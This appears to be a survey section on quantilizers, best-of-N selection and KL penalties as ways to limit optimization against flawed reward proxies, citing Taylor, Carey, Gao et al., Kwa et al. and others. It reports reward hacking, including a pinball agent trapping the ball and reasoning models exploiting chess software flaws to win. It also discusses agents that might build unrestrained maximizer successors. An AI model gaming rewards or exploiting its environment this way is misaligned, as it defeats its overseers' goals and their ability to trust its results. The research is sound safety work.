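The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution has low expected harm. Taylor considered the possibility that most ordinary actions have either very good or very bad remote effects, just as a small disturbance can eventually change the weather. People cannot predict these effects, and the good ones may cancel the bad ones on average, but the guarantee is based only on the harm. Suppose that every action has an even chance of doing 1,000 units of remote good or 1,000 units of remote harm. The average effect is zero, but the expected harm is 500, so the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is 50,000. That limit is useless because no action can do more than 1,000 units of harm.

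If the proxy had no connection with the remote effects, good and bad effects would still roughly cancel among the top actions, so the quantilizer would not necessarily do harm. But a very capable system could predict these effects, and a flawed proxy might favor the harmful ones. The quantilizer could then lose the benefits that made ordinary behavior acceptable while keeping the harms. MIRI mentions a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires the agent to have a low impact only in a restricted domain. Taylor hoped it would give more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

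It is also unclear how to obtain a trusted distribution. One natural source is a model of a person, but a very accurate model might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose from. With a less accurate model, the variety would come from the model's mistakes. One answer is to vary the person's circumstances slightly, for example by listing the options in a different order or supposing that the person had just thought of a random word, and to collect the resulting actions. This should work for most decisions, but it could make some worse if the changed detail is relevant, such as the room's temperature when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

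Even if designers had a distribution, they would have trouble measuring its average harm. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* noted that they would have to run the supposedly safe agent many times, and so sample its most dangerous behavior too. Rare disasters matter most here. If γ leads to catastrophe once in a million choices, a 0.001-quantilizer may do so once in a thousand, and a test with 10,000 samples from γ would probably miss the problem. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build.

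### The objection from bits

One forum critic considers quantilizers a failure because they achieve roughly as much as a maximizer limited to a short output. A q-quantilizer corresponds to a maximizer limited to about log₂(1/q) bits for specifying its plan, which is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = one in a million.

The critic first considers a fixed list of plans sampled from γ by a random-number generator that anyone can rerun. About one in every 1/q plans belongs to the top fraction, so the first of these usually appears within a few times 1/q entries. Naming its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so a maximizer with that many bits can do at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, the critic assumes that plans can include instructions such as walking to a computer and running a certain program, and that γ favors plans with short descriptions. The best plan that fits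 into n bits then has a probability under γ not much smaller than 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must do at least as well as that plan. According to the critic, MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with the idea.

The comparison is a useful warning that a small q permits a great deal of optimization. But its second half assumes a base distribution in which any short program is fairly likely, and a distribution of human actions is not like that, because a plan can be easy to describe and still be something almost nobody would do. Twenty bits used to choose among a million things a person might do are much less dangerous than twenty bits used to choose among all short programs, which is the reason for using a base distribution of human actions.

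### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

A satisficer can meet its threshold by building a maximizer. MIRI argued that a quantilizer can avoid this, because maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If handing decisions over to a maximizer is very unlikely under γ, the quantilizer will tend not to do it, even when doing so would raise the proxy score. Arbital counts quantilizers as progress for this reason. According to Arbital's *Other-izing*, finding a reflectively stable rule that a realistic agent could follow is an open problem. Meliorizing, in which an agent changes its policy only for a better one, does not solve it, since becoming a maximizer could count as an improvement.

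Other researchers at MIRI later argued that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

Both claims can be true, because any reluctance to build a maximizer comes from γ. Suppose plans to build one have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under γ and rank above all other plans on the proxy. A 0.01-quantilizer would then choose such a plan 1 percent of the time, and a 0.0001-quantilizer would always choose one. If γ gave these plans zero probability, no quantilizer would ever choose them. An agent whose base distribution was equally likely to produce a quantilizing successor and a maximizing one would have no reason to prefer the quantilizer. The risk of choosing a maximizer therefore depends largely on how common it is to build optimizers, and people who work on hard technical problems build them regularly.

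According to a more general argument, no agent will keep choosing at random once it can rewrite itself. If an agent has a single utility function, a lottery over several actions can be optimal only if all of them are optimal. A quantilizer's draw includes actions with different scores, so an agent that judged the draw by its proxy would want to remove the lower ones. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* responds with an agent that considers a set of possible utility functions and judges each policy by the one under which it does worst. For this agent, a lottery can be strictly better than any single action, because the single action might be where the proxy is wrong. The post proves that such an agent has no incentive to switch to a different goal later, as long as it updates its set of utility functions in a particular way as it learns. Awkwardly, this update depends on what the agent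 would have done if events had gone differently.

A commenter replied that most of the difficulty lies in the proof's assumption that the proxy is accurate on average under γ. If that assumption holds, plans that build a harmful optimizer must be very rare under γ, and an ordinary quantilizer is already as safe from them as the bound guarantees. But simple base distributions do not clearly separate plans that create optimizers from plans that don't, so plans that create them may fill most of the top of the ranking. The commenter suggested drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and having the agent assume worse outcomes whenever a plan crosses one. But an agent that applied these boundaries to everything in the world, and not only to its own behavior, would have a reason to stop people from crossing them too.

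## Limiting optimization against imperfect rewards in trained systems

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that its designers trust, and one way to get it is to record people doing the task. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing such demonstrations gives the best guarantee, then tested the method on three simulated tasks. In more recent work with language models, the base distribution is the range of answers a model gives before any selection.

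### When quantilizing beats imitating or maximizing

Carey splits the true utility into the proxy and an unstated part, which covers everything the designers care about but left out of the proxy. Like Taylor, Carey assumes that the unstated part lowers the true utility of the trusted behavior by only a limited amount on average. The best strategy then depends on how much the unstated part can change the true utility.

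Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the unstated part can lower the score by any amount but cannot raise it, which is the case Taylor analyzed. If the unstated part can lower the score by at most a known amount but can raise it without limit, either maximizing the proxy or copying the demonstrations gives the best guarantee. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the best quantilizer guaranteed a true utility of about 956. If no plan could do more than 30 units of harm, taking the top plan would guarantee 970.

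If the unstated part can raise or lower the score without limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. The demonstrations a quantilizer discards might have had large hidden benefits that offset hidden harm in the ones it keeps. Taylor had a similar worry about remote effects.

Carey also warns against a common compromise, in which an agent maximizes a weighted sum of its proxy score and its similarity to the demonstrations. Such an agent can settle on a single action that is extremely rare among the demonstrations. In that case, even if the demonstrations do little harm on average, that doesn't limit how much harm the action could do in ways the proxy doesn't measure.

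### Carey's three tasks

Each task had a deliberately flawed proxy. Carey compared quantilizers with an imitator, trained to copy all the demonstrations, and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True utility | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
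| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers achieved higher true utility than the maximizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q were barely better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results by reporting that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

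The theory also failed to predict where quantilizing would help. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, because the unstated penalty there could only lower the score. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these agents learned an approximation from a limited sample. The sample shrinks as q falls, and one percent of the demonstrations is only about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

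### Best-of-N and overoptimization

A language model removes this shortage, since it can produce as many samples as its developers will pay for. Developers usually use these samples for best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Increasing N optimizes the proxy harder.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a system is optimized too far against an imperfect reward model. Because human judgment is too expensive to consult at every step, they used a "gold" reward model in its place and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They then measured both scores as they optimized against the proxy. Past a certain point, overoptimization occurred, meaning that the gold score fell while the proxy score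 kept rising.

A simple case shows how best-of-N produces this pattern. Suppose the true utility of an answer equals its percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5 percent are worthless because they exploit a flaw in the reward model. The expected true utility of best-of-N is then

N / (N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1)

A single answer is worth 0.45 on average. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.62, but best-of-10 yields 0.52 and best-of-100 about 0.006, because a batch of 100 almost always contains one of the worthless answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

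Khalaf and colleagues proved that the expected true reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem includes the case in which more optimization always helps, although they call reward hacking inevitable. In practice, a developer who finds a peak does not need to look for a second, higher one.

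### A quantilizer for language models

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposed a small change to best-of-N whose guarantee does not get worse as N grows. The system still draws N answers and ranks them, but returns a random answer from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks at random from the top 50.

This is the simple sampling method for building a quantilizer, with q = 1/M, and it becomes more exact as N grows. Sriraman and Block derived the rule by maximizing the expected proxy reward minus a penalty on any probability above M times its base value. They do not cite Taylor, so they seem to have rediscovered the method independently. Carey had noted an earlier case, in which Mishra and colleagues arrived at quantilizing in 2017 while working on planning with learned models.

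Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the probability that an answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting half. The reward model's error, ε, is roughly how often it picks the wrong winner between two ordinary answers. For any comparison policy, the amount by which the new rule's win rate falls short is at most a constant times

Mε + E_M + 1/N

The first term is the damage from the reward model's mistakes. Every answer, including those the reward model misjudges, is capped at M times its probability under the base model. The second term is the loss caused by that cap, measured by how much of the comparison policy's probability lies above it. If the comparison policy gives some answer 5 percent of the time and the base model gives it 0.1 percent of the time, a cap of 20 allows 2 percent, and the other 3 percentage points count toward E_M. The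 last term comes from using a finite sample and shrinks as N grows.

In the corresponding bound for best-of-N, N also multiplies the error, because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times more likely. Suppose the reward model misjudges one pair in 1,000, so ε = 0.001. With M = 20, the first term is 0.02 regardless of how many samples the system draws. For best-of-1,000, Nε is 1, so the bound gives no information, because win rates always lie between 0 and 1.

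The new rule performs only slightly worse on the proxy. By the reward model's rankings, a random pick from the top 50 of 1,000 answers beats a fresh answer at least 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for the top answer. Sriraman and Block also proved that no method based on sampling and scoring can improve much on this guarantee in the worst case. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N also comes close to it, and they expect best-of-N to remain the more common method where a decline at large N is not a concern. The paper contains no experiments.

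Drawing more samples no longer does harm, but setting M too high can. In the example where the top 5 percent of answers are worthless, M = 4 gives an expected true utility of about 0.68 with a large sample, which is higher than best-of-N achieves for any N. M = 20 restricts the draw to almost exactly the worthless answers.

### Why win rates miss rare disasters

In a win rate, a catastrophic answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one. Suppose one in a million of the base model's answers is disastrous and the reward model ranks it first. Best-of-1,000 returns it whenever it appears, or about once in 1,000 batches, which lowers the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Sriraman and Block rely on this insensitivity, observing that the examples earlier researchers used to show that best-of-N is suboptimal involve rare outputs with extreme rewards, which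 barely affect win rates.

Taylor's cost bound covers the disaster and applies to Sriraman and Block's rule because that rule obeys the same density cap. The disastrous answer appears in about one batch in 1,000, and a random pick from the top 50 then selects it one time in 50. The overall chance is 1 in 50,000, or 20 times the base model's rate. If the disaster costs a million units, the expected cost is 1 unit for the base model, 20 for the random pick and 1,000 for best-of-1,000. These factors can still multiply over a long series of separately selected answers.

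### The density cap and the KL penalty

Developers also optimize against reward models during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust the model itself to score higher, and usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / γ(a))

Here γ is the original model's distribution and P is the new one. The logarithm measures how much more likely each answer has become, and the sum averages this over the new model's answers. An extreme change in an answer's probability can therefore add very little to the sum if the new model rarely gives that answer.

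Suppose training moves 1 percent of the probability onto an answer that the original model gives once in a billion times. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.15 nats (units based on natural logarithms), but the answer has become ten million times more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a KL divergence of about 3 nats, 20 times as much, but it never makes any answer more than 20 times more likely. The quantilizer is therefore much safer for preventing rare disasters, even though the first change looks far milder when measured by KL divergence.

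*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this weakness can make the penalty fail entirely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the average proxy score is 0 and one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. Raising the combined probability of such answers to one in 100,000 adds about 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With still rarer and higher-scoring answers, the average can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. If the high scores are errors and the true utility is light-tailed, the resulting true utility is no better than the original model's.

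Such a model would behave normally nearly all the time, so observers would have trouble detecting the problem from its answers. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the result, objected that training would have to produce some of the extreme scores, and that developers could spot them as outliers. The author agreed to soften "impossible" to "difficult", but worried about future training methods that people could not inspect in this way. The discussion also mentions capping how much likelier any action may become, a remedy similar to quantilizing.

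Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed errors, and the evidence mostly pointed to light tails. They also searched for token sequences that would get unusually high scores from one model. Using the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and they expect heavy tails to be more likely when rewards depend on real-world outcomes such as financial returns.

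Light tails in the reward error do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that they prevent the failure if the error is also independent of the true utility, but Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimization anyway. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error and the true utility are not independent, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse.

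They also considered an agent that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold, and noted that this could represent a satisficer. If the error in the score is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true utility of the chosen answers back to the base average. A quantilizer has the same problem if q becomes too small, because the answers it draws from then score highly mostly because of error.

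### Finding the limit

In principle, developers could calculate a limit from the proxy's known error. If ε is 0.001 and they accept a loss of 0.02 from the first term of Sriraman and Block's bound, M can be as high as 20. But if the reward model misjudges one pair in ten, the same loss would require an M of 0.2, and M cannot be below 1. The bound would then give no useful guarantee, although the rule might still work well in practice.

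HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true reward scores to calculate the N at which further optimization stops helping. It needs the true scores only once, for calibration, so they could come from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune with small proxy models trained on the preferences of AlpacaRM, a reward model they treated as the true reward. HedgeTune found this point when overoptimization occurred, but when the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best setting was no optimization.

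HedgeTune finds the point at which a proxy stops agreeing with AlpacaRM, which is itself a proxy for human judgment, so it may not contradict the argument by Maier and colleagues that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. Calibration on one model's ordinary answers may also miss failures that appear only in more capable systems. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models, instructed to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that they could not win legally. Besides early stopping, Maier and colleagues suggest limiting a model's size or expressive power so that training cannot optimize it beyond a certain point.

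Another approach sets a threshold on the reward model's score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that a system need only reach an adequate score on secondary goals, such as harmlessness, instead of maximizing every score. On a scale from −36 to 0, about 90 percent of answers scoring above −12 were harmless, which supports the idea that higher scores bring diminishing returns. But roughly 10 percent of the answers above the threshold were not harmless, and that share could change once a system searches for answers that pass.

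### Do trained systems stop at a target?

The methods so far limit a system from outside. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) instead tested whether language models would respect limits described in their instructions. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step the model chose how much to add, and it lost points if the quantity strayed too far in either direction. The tests ran for 100 steps, with ten trials for each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

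Both models largely succeeded when they had to control one quantity. When they had to control two independent quantities, they often managed both for a while and then drove one far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was more than 200 above a target of 100. In another, it added increasingly large amounts and finished almost 11,000 above the target.

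This differs from ordinary proxy gaming because overshooting lowered the models' scores. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been repeating their own earlier actions or reverting to a habit of maximizing learned in training, but they did not test these explanations. Some trials went well throughout, and they describe examples of failure but give no overall rates. The results are evidence that the problem can occur, but weaker evidence that current models have it, because both models tested are far less capable than those of late 2026.

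Limits built into the reward can fail too. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained reinforcement learning agents with a reward for relieving a need, comparable to hunger, and proved that the total reward they could earn this way was capped. In both tasks, the agents learned to relieve the need without solving the task, even though solving it would have earned more at every setting the researchers checked. When the agents could satisfy the need by themselves, they did worse than with no such reward. The cap limited how much they could gain from the shortcut, but training still settled on it. A modest penalty for resetting the need led the agents to solve the task again.
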